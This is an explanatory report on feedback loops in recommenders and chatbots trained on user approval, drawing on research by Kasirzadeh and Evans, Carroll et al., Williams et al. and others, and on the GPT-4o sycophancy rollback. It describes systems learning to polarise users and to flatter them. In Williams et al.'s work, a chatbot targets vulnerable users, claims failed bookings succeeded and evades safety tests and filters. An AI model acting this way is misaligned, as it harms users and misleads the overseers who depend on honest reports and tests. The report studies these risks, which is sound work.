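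The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles to identify their views. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on these, and after that mainly left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise, got articles that matched their original tastes. The pattern also appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

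A rough calculation shows why the opposing articles came early. Showing a strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected number of clicks by 0.3. If it raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article from 40 to 44 percent, the site needs eight more left-wing articles to make up the loss. There is time for this early in a session of 30 articles, but not near the end. (The rise of 4 points is an invented figure.)

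Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the result with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. The rule earned about as much reward. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly produced manipulation when a mostly harmless strategy would have done nearly as well. In this simulation, a designer could therefore have given up the manipulative strategy with little loss of reward.

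The experiment supports the fourth premise only under favourable conditions. The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy, so that a failure to tamper could not be blamed on poor training. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and is more practical for a large platform, lacks that guarantee. Real feedback is also slower and noisier than in the experiment. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) notes that days or weeks can pass before a user interacts with a recommended item.

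### Estimating and penalising preference shift

One proposed safeguard is to score recommendations with a fixed model of what a user likes, so that the system gets no extra reward for changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the outdated model would keep politics out of her feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers need to distinguish changes the system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

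The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues attempts this before a recommender goes live. It trains a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers users' preferences and predicts how these would shift under a new recommender. The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with others that they consider reasonably safe. Let *x*ₜ describe the item a user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ her actual preferences, and *s*ₜ the safe ones. The distance between the two paths is the expected value of

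Σ (*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*s*ₜ)

where each product measures how well the item matches the preferences. The distance is large if the user likes what she is choosing only because her preferences have moved.

Safe preferences were either the user's initial ones or the "natural" ones she would have developed if she had received random recommendations. The penalised versions were trained to maximise engagement plus the value of the recommended items under both kinds of safe preferences.

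One experiment used simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Most users' tastes started near 130 degrees, but their choices were more predictable when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their tastes toward those directions.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Total |
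|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that had almost no value by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalised recommender's high total is unsurprising, because its training maximised that total.

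A company could not observe preferences directly, so the result for the model trained only on past records is more useful. A long-horizon recommender trained using this model scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, judged by the simulated users' true preferences. The model overestimated how well unpenalised recommenders would do, but its estimates for penalised ones were still higher.

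The method must assume how people's choices reflect their preferences, and its estimates are worse if that assumption is wrong. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because a random feed will mostly show celebrities if most of the site's videos are about them. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

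### Which preferences should judge the system?

Even a perfect forecast of how a user will change doesn't determine whether the change is good. In the two-video example, suppose the rewards measure how much the user likes each video when she watches it. Over three steps, showing B yields a total reward of 3.2, while showing A yields 3. But by her original tastes, each showing of B is worth only 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The company could defend showing B on the grounds that she is now more satisfied, but she might originally have wanted to avoid having her tastes changed in this way.

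Carroll and colleagues study this conflict by letting a person's reward function change over time. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who initially objects to them. The first showing is worth −100 to him and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each showing is worth 100. If the system adds up his reactions at the time of each showing, the total goes from −100 to 0 to 100, so influencing him yields a net reward from the third step.

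They compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Changing her pays if her later self is easier to please |
| The user at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The system may lock in her old views or make her unhappy later |
| The user as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her develop any further than that |
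| The user at each moment, provided that the system does not alter how her preferences develop | It may have to do almost nothing |
| The user now, with no later steps counted | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of herself that she could become | All of them may agree only on the system doing nothing |

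Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences does not always work, even though it seems to remove the incentive to change her mind, since doing so can't change the score. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still maximising the preferences he started with.

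The last row of the table is the most cautious answer. If EU_θ(*π*) is the expected total reward of policy *π* according to preferences *θ*, the system may use *π* only if

EU_θ(*π*) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every *θ* the person could come to have

Bob's original self would reject a system that shows him conspiracy theories, so the rule forbids that influence. But the rule could also block influence that most people would welcome. If the same numbers described violin lessons that a boy hates at first and later loves, many parents would choose the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that the right answer may depend on what the numbers represent and not on the numbers themselves.

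They conclude that all eight answers either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a general theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a friend usually has no financial interest in how someone changes, whereas a platform often does.

### How far the contrast with static learning holds

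*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (AIhub, 2022), by some of the researchers behind Reward Reports, argues that reinforcement learning complicates the risks known from supervised learning because it can learn from feedback over time. The simulations partly support this contrast.

A short-sighted system can also change people a great deal. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users ended up 3.72 (5.71 − 1.99) from their initial preferences with the short-sighted recommender and 7.57 (7.49 + 0.08) with the long-horizon one. By this measure, a recommender that ignored all later reward still caused about half as much shift. A static model that a company keeps retraining could do the same, as in the simulations where feedback alone pushed users' interests to extremes. Users are no better off when such a change is a side effect than when the system is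 rewarded for causing it.

The difference between static and long-horizon recommenders matters more for choosing a remedy. If a static recommender happens to push people towards angry videos, a company can limit those videos, and the training objective won't reward finding a substitute. If a long-horizon recommender were rewarded for the change in people, it would also be rewarded for finding another way to produce it. Better training would make it more likely to succeed, judging by the 60 percent threshold in the news simulation.

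Short horizons weaken the incentive to change people but don't remove it, because clickbait and outer loops can still reward influence. Systems that don't use reinforcement learning can have the same incentive, since an optimal predictor can gain by making people more predictable. The incentive depends on whether the objective counts the effects of changing people, which for a retrained model can depend on how the company selects it.

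### Warnings and commercial use

Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that algorithms designed to maximise clicks have changed users' preferences to make them more predictable, and have pushed users towards more extreme content. Russell suggested that this contributed substantially to the resurgence of fascism. The experiments on YouTube, Facebook and X don't support such a large claim, though they can't rule out slow effects. Whittlestone and colleagues argue more modestly that a reward can capture exactly what a company wants and still harm its users or society. They also warn that people could deliberately use deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, to find out which messages persuade each person most.

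*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more "agentic": loosely specified tasks, direct effects on the world, the pursuit of goals, and long-term planning. Chan and colleagues expect such systems to cause harms that are widespread or slow to appear, often to people the designers did not consider. They insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the humans who build and use it. According to another abstract on Chan's page at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers do not intend it.

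Some large platforms were already using reinforcement learning by the time of these warnings. Whittlestone and colleagues reported in 2021 that Facebook used it to send more relevant notifications, though they thought technical problems were still preventing widespread deployment. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement and cited work by YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved performance. Their 2024 paper cited a study on using reinforcement learning to increase user retention in a short-video recommender with around a billion users.

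This is good evidence that companies were optimising for later engagement, which is the third premise. It doesn't show that their systems had learned to increase engagement by changing users' preferences, because a recommender can also keep people coming back by showing them better videos. The evidence also dates from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how far ahead any commercial recommender optimises in 2026.

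Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that regulators find ways to require transparency about where recommender systems use deep reinforcement learning. A rule limited to that information would not cover a company that trains only short-sighted models but keeps whichever one has the highest viewing after three months. To cover that case, the rule would also have to make the company disclose how it chooses between models and over what period it compares them.

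## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers can reward a model for winning people's approval, much as a video site rewards a recommender for viewing time. Whether this creates a feedback loop depends on whose approval they use.

### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent, but it may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more useful by training it to produce answers that people rate highly, or that a model predicts they would rate highly.

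The developer first trains the language model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. It predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

so a lead of one point means that about 73 percent of people would choose A. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

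Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and a number *β* sets its strength. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting odds of giving A rather than B by

e^((*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)/*β*)

Suppose 73 percent of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, and the starting model flatters 10 percent of the time. If *β* is 0.5, the trained chatbot will flatter 45 percent of the time. If *β* is 0.25, it will flatter 86 percent of the time, even though 27 percent of people prefer the frank answer.

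Training a chatbot on people's approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without giving better answers. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots comes from RLHF. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites some evidence that RLHF contributes, but notes that the text a model first learns from may account for part of it.

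### Hired raters and ordinary users

Developers have usually paid people to compare chatbots' answers. These raters score answers to other people's questions, so their later scores don't change if an answer persuades a user to quit her job.

When a developer trains a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its replies, those ratings determine its reward. Anything the chatbot does to users' mood, beliefs or trust can then affect that reward. According to Williams and colleagues, developers find this kind of training attractive because the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the chatbot can learn to suit different people.

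Using hired raters doesn't prevent flattery. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. But a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it has access to earlier conversations.

Users also rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. Someone who gets bad medical advice may press thumbs-up that evening and fall ill a month later, when she is unlikely to go back and change the rating. Many users never rate replies at all. The developer learns only from the replies that users rated, just as a lender with selective labels learns only from the loans it approved.

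### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, OpenAI reported in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

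The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

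An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making the main signal worse. Suppose it scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If thumbs get a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer wins only if

1 − *w* > 1.5*w*

which means that *w* must be below 40 percent. A developer could raise the weight from 10 to 35 percent in small steps, see the frank answer win every time, and lose it at the next step. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

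OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much people use the product. If the reward based on these ratings had taught the model to seek approval, a trial that measured approval would record the fault as an improvement. The expert testers' doubts were the only evidence in the review that did not come from scores, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to them.

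The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

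Training a chatbot on users' long-term satisfaction might catch advice that people regret a week later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and measuring it over a longer period can reward a system for changing people. For example, a user who had come to depend on the chatbot might report being very satisfied with it.

The case is the best public evidence that users' approval can push a widely used chatbot in a harmful direction. But the causal claim is OpenAI's own early assessment of several changes made at once, and neither account reports a comparison with a version trained without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The accounts also cover only one pass through the loop, from users to model. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether its flattery changed people, or whether their ratings would have made the next version worse.

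Neither account says that OpenAI would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) write in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that AI companies disclose little about how they use feedback in later updates.

### A chatbot that learns whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues simulated many rounds of the process, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the feedback those users would give. The researchers then trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations before the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than the usual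 methods, which compare two answers.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, and even give advice on carrying it out |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip or ignore the error |
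| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot's earlier training discouraged it and the chatbot found it only through random variation in its answers. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

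Some users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. In a further experiment on personal problems, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

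A simple calculation shows why a chatbot trained on approval would target gameable users. Suppose these users account for 2 percent of conversations and reward only harmful answers, while everyone else rewards only good ones. A chatbot that always answers well gets approval in 98 percent of conversations, and one that always answers harmfully gets it in 2 percent. One that can tell the users apart and answer each group accordingly gets it in all of them. This is only 2 percentage points better than always answering well, but training still favors the higher approval rate.

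The same small share makes the behaviour hard to find. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one with a gameable user, but would see only two on average. A standard test might include none, because its questions don't contain the personal details that set off the harmful answers. On published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as the original. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse.

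### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. The filter was much worse at recognising this as harmful. Users might also never discover it, whereas they would learn of a false booking when they got to the airport.

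The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent. But a developer who read the reasoning to catch manipulation would have found mostly expressions of concern for the user.

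The chatbots learned manipulation even though these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they didn't need a long planning horizon. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. They expect better training methods to change that.

### What simulated users can't settle

The simulated users gave harmful feedback because the researchers designed them to. The experiments therefore show what training does with such feedback and say nothing about how common it is. Williams and colleagues argue that it need not be common, since 2 percent is enough, and that some real people do reward validation. This is plausible. But real users' ratings are also inconsistent and sparse, and a chatbot would have to pick out the vulnerable minority from weaker clues than a character sketch written for the purpose. (The researchers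 report that the result did not depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.)

The setting in which users try something harmful is the only one where the chatbot changes what a user does in the world and then receives feedback shaped by that change. This makes it the most complete feedback loop in the experiment, but it is also the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that users always enjoy the result.

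Simulated users also can't get better or worse, become dependent, notice after a month that they have been badly advised, or warn their friends. Testing the process on real people would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot expected to manipulate them, which the researchers rejected as costly and possibly unethical.

### When users' reactions help

Users point out mistakes as well as expressing approval, and a developer who ignored their comments on mistakes would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how useful such comments are by asking models to revise faulty answers with and without them. On real conversations, the comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for a smaller one.

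These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments matched those of human checkers only weakly. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, and the model's judgments closely matched people's. Comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78 percent.

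Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at real cases where only the revision made with the user's comment had solved the problem. A strong language model, asked to choose the better revision, chose the successful one 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. This is a problem for developers who want to replace users with automatic judges or use such judges to filter out unreliable user ratings.

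A comment such as "You have mixed up cause and effect" can be checked against the answer and shows what to change, while a thumbs-up shows only that someone was pleased. The researchers also kept only comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded about half. Their results support training on specific, checkable corrections, but they don't show that general approval is a safe reward.

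### A small model that learns from polite users

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. A small language model did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 127 such "lives", some for a year, and varied who acted as judge.

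Before any learning, the model scored 13 out of 100 on a fixed exam. When the judge had access to the true outcome of every purchase, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In the year-long runs, a self-judging model that also received the user's comments peaked at 52 and ended at 5. This resembles model collapse, since the model was training on its own badly filtered output.

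Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. One version failed because it treated gratitude as a sign of success. After the model bought nothing, a shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction the top score. Three of five lives collapsed after the model learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night, which in the shop meant that it almost stopped buying things.

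A stricter judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of five lives then did nearly as well as those with the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had few lessons, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Across 97 lives in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

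In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the resulting training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Interpreting reactions more accurately would not fix this, because the customers didn't know the model had failed.

Kongsilp's models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and he designed the shop's users himself. A chatbot is unlikely to stop working after one polite thank-you if its company mixes users' ratings with many other rewards, as OpenAI does. But the more general problem, that users approve results they can't check, applies to large models too. The ticket buyers in Williams and colleagues' simulation couldn't check their results either, and the chatbot learned to exploit this.

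### Audiences that train different chatbots

If conservatives and liberals choose different chatbots, and each chatbot is trained on its own users' approval, the chatbots may become more different and attract still more divided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues divide this loop into three steps: people's politics affect which chatbot they choose, their feedback changes the chatbot, and that change affects later choices.

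The evidence for the first link comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy in each pair learned from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic, and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. Their answers differed on 12 to 41 percent of the questions, depending on the model. In all five training runs of each model, the differences on average matched the politics of the audience.

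Some of the disagreement may be random, because the researchers did not compare two copies trained separately on the same audience. The consistent political direction is better evidence of an effect than the amount of disagreement. The size of the effect depended heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. With gentler training, two of the models disagreed with their copies on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. The researchers chose the 90-to-10 audience split as a stress test, and real audiences are less lopsided.

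The effect nearly disappeared when all the feedback came from the whole population. In a single run with a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 32 percent of questions when each learned from its own audience, 17 percent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 4 percent when all of it did.

The third link is untested. Nobody has shown that people notice the differences produced by this kind of training and choose accordingly. Törnberg and colleagues instead connected the links in a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots. To set how strongly users respond to politics, they used the formula

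*g* = tanh(*αd*)

where *g* is the gap between the parties in how often they choose a given chatbot, *d* measures how different the chatbots seem politically, and *α* is users' sensitivity to it. When the earlier experiment paid people for accuracy, the gap was about 20 percentage points. If the perceived difference was 0.1, *α* must be about 2, and doubling the difference would raise the gap to about 38 points.

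Small initial differences between the chatbots grew when users were sensitive enough and the chatbots learned fast enough. The growth almost disappeared if the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each chatbot learned from random users. The experimental data were compatible with both growing and stable differences, because nobody knows how much difference people perceive between existing chatbots. The study therefore identifies a possible feedback loop and a way to weaken it, but does not show that the loop is occurring.

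A single chatbot could also tell each political side what it wants to hear. In an exploratory test, one model gave different answers to about a fifth of the questions depending on whether the user said she was a Democrat or a Republican. Such a product might keep both audiences, and its answers might look balanced on average.

### Loops that need no retraining

All these loops work by changing the model's weights, but a chatbot with fixed weights can still be part of a loop.

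For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that her sister hasn't answered a message. The chatbot suggests that the sister may be angry, and the woman assumes this in her next questions. The chatbot saves a note that she has a difficult relationship with her sister. A week later, it uses the note to advise her to keep some distance at a family dinner. The sister feels snubbed and becomes colder, and the woman reports this in their next conversation. This feedback loop runs through the conversation, the chatbot's stored memory and the sister's behavior, without the developer updating anything.

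If the developer repeated its tests, it would find the model unchanged, because the difference comes from what the woman now tells the model and what it has stored about her. Deleting the note would remove one source of the difference but not the other, because her sister would still be cold toward her.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, hypothesize that chatbots may create tighter feedback loops than social media feeds do. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument that answers the user's latest objection. Users also explain their worries to a chatbot in words, which reveals more than clicks, and the chatbot's memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one day to the next. The researchers also note that advice is often supposed to change people, so a change is not in itself evidence of harm.

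Without retraining, users' approval can't change the chatbot's weights to favor replies that make the sisters' quarrel worse. But its instructions can still give it a goal. Suppose a shop tells a chatbot to write marketing emails that get as many clicks as possible and shows it the results of the previous ones. If false claims that stock is running out get the most clicks, the chatbot may write more of them based on those results alone.

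### What repeated use does to people

For any of these loops to change society, chatbots have to change people. Several experiments suggest that they can, at least for a while.

In one of the larger studies, *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile based on a survey they had filled in, and a control group's chatbot received no information about them. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the feedback loop ran only through the summaries.

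Most of the main results were null. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions, report more intimate conversations, feel more comfortable asking it for advice, or feel more regret about sharing information. This is evidence against the common assumption that personalisation makes a chatbot much more influential, though five days may be too short for such effects to appear.

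Over the five days, people in all three groups felt somewhat closer to the chatbot with each session and thought it more competent and useful. After the study, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. People in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people, while those in the survey group were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

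The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of this came from using one. People may have grown used to the study itself, and the topic of conversation changed every day. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

One result suggests that memory may create a feedback loop. People revealed more facts about themselves with each session, and the number rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.1 extra disclosures per session. By the fifth day, that adds up to about 0.4 extra disclosures per conversation, compared with an average of around three. The chatbot's summaries drew on what people had said, so more disclosure would give it more to use the next day. But the result was exploratory, the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons, and the overall difference between the memory and control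 groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

Akbulut and colleagues did not set out to make their chatbots sycophantic. They cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) in which flattering advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others. They also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that using a sycophantic chatbot over time left people less satisfied with human company.

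These effects matter for training because people may reward the advice that causes them. Williams and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people can give higher ratings to answers that support their existing biases. If flattery makes people less considerate and also earns higher ratings, a developer who trains a chatbot on those ratings will make it flatter users more. There is some evidence for each step, but it comes from separate studies with different people and chatbots.

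The effects are not all harmful. Li and colleagues mention research in which people felt briefly less lonely after using AI companions. Akbulut and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on people's social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend.

### Half a loop at a time

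In a complete feedback loop, people's feedback changes the model, the changed model changes people, and their later feedback changes the model again.

| Evidence | Does feedback change the model? | Does the model change people? | Do changed people train it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, in OpenAI's assessment | Not measured | No, because OpenAI withdrew it |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Assumed, in one setting | Yes, in that setting |
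| Kongsilp | Yes | Left out | No |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Yes, with artificial feedback | Assumed to affect their choice of chatbot | Only in a simulation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Only what it remembers | Perhaps, over five days | No |

The evidence that feedback changes models is strong, because researchers can repeat the experiments on their own computers. The evidence about how models affect people is more limited, and it comes from models that did not learn from the people in the study. None of these studies followed real users and a model learning from them over several rounds.

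To fill part of this gap, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for measures of how people's behaviour shifts, datasets of conversations over long periods, and training methods that account for slow harms. They list five controlled studies of chatbot users that lasted three to twelve weeks. Such studies can isolate causes, but people drop out, volunteers may be unusual, and participants who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently.

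Mitchell and colleagues would like models to estimate people's loneliness or dependence from what they write, so that developers could spot problems early. They warn that unvalidated estimates can be poor. If the estimates were used as a training reward, a chatbot could improve its score by getting people to write as if they were less lonely.

Long studies of people would still miss the loop if the chatbot stayed the same or its developer updated it in secret. Törnberg and colleagues' shuffled feedback suggests a better experiment. A developer could randomly divide consenting users into several communities and train one version of a chatbot for each. Some versions would learn from their own community's ratings and others from ratings drawn at random from all the communities. After several rounds, researchers would compare the communities using measures that play no part in training, such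 as how often people see their friends or whether they still stand by decisions they made on the chatbot's advice. If people changed more in the communities that trained their own chatbot, the loop would be the likely cause. The developer would also need a rule for stopping early if a version started to harm its users. The GPT-4o case suggests that users' ratings would be the wrong way to detect that harm.

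## Documenting and regulating systems that change after deployment

Developers choose before release what a system will optimise, and feedback loops develop afterwards. A written record of those choices can help someone trace a harm to its cause. The choices also affect who gains and who loses. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in a 2022 white paper that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy", and they called it a political decision for many systems in their 2023 paper on Reward Reports.

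The 2023 paper by Gilbert and colleagues includes a hypothetical example based on Project Flow, a traffic simulator. Near a freeway exit in Oakland, a controller run by California's transport department, Caltrans, advises self-driving cars when to speed up, brake or change lanes. Its purpose is to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, and its reward at each moment is

25 − |25 − *v*| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − *h*ᵢ, 0)

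Here *v* is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and *h*ᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car *i* and the vehicle ahead. The first 25 rewards every moment without a crash, because a crash ends the simulation. The other terms penalise speeds above or below 25 metres per second (about 55 miles an hour) and gaps of less than a second.

Suppose traffic would speed up from 20 to 21 metres per second if ten cars cut their gaps from 1 second to 0.5. With a weight of 0.1 on gaps, the shorter gaps lower the controller's score by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the extra speed raises it by 1, so the controller recommends them. With a weight of 0.3, the shorter gaps would lower the score by 1.5, and the controller would not recommend them. The weight therefore determines how much tailgating the controller accepts in exchange for faster traffic. In the example, the public bodies involved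 agree on the numbers, but a company with its own fleet could choose them alone.

The argument is strongest when one company's system dominates something public; nobody would call the reward for a chess program political. Engineers have always made such trade-offs, but those who time traffic lights usually answer to a city government, while a fleet operator answers mainly to its owners. The white paper also rejects the idea that designers could work out the right reward for a city from enough data. No complete list of what residents care about exists, and residents work out part of it by complaining, boycotting services and changing local laws.

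### Four choices and the risk in each

The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues identifies four design choices and ties a risk to each.

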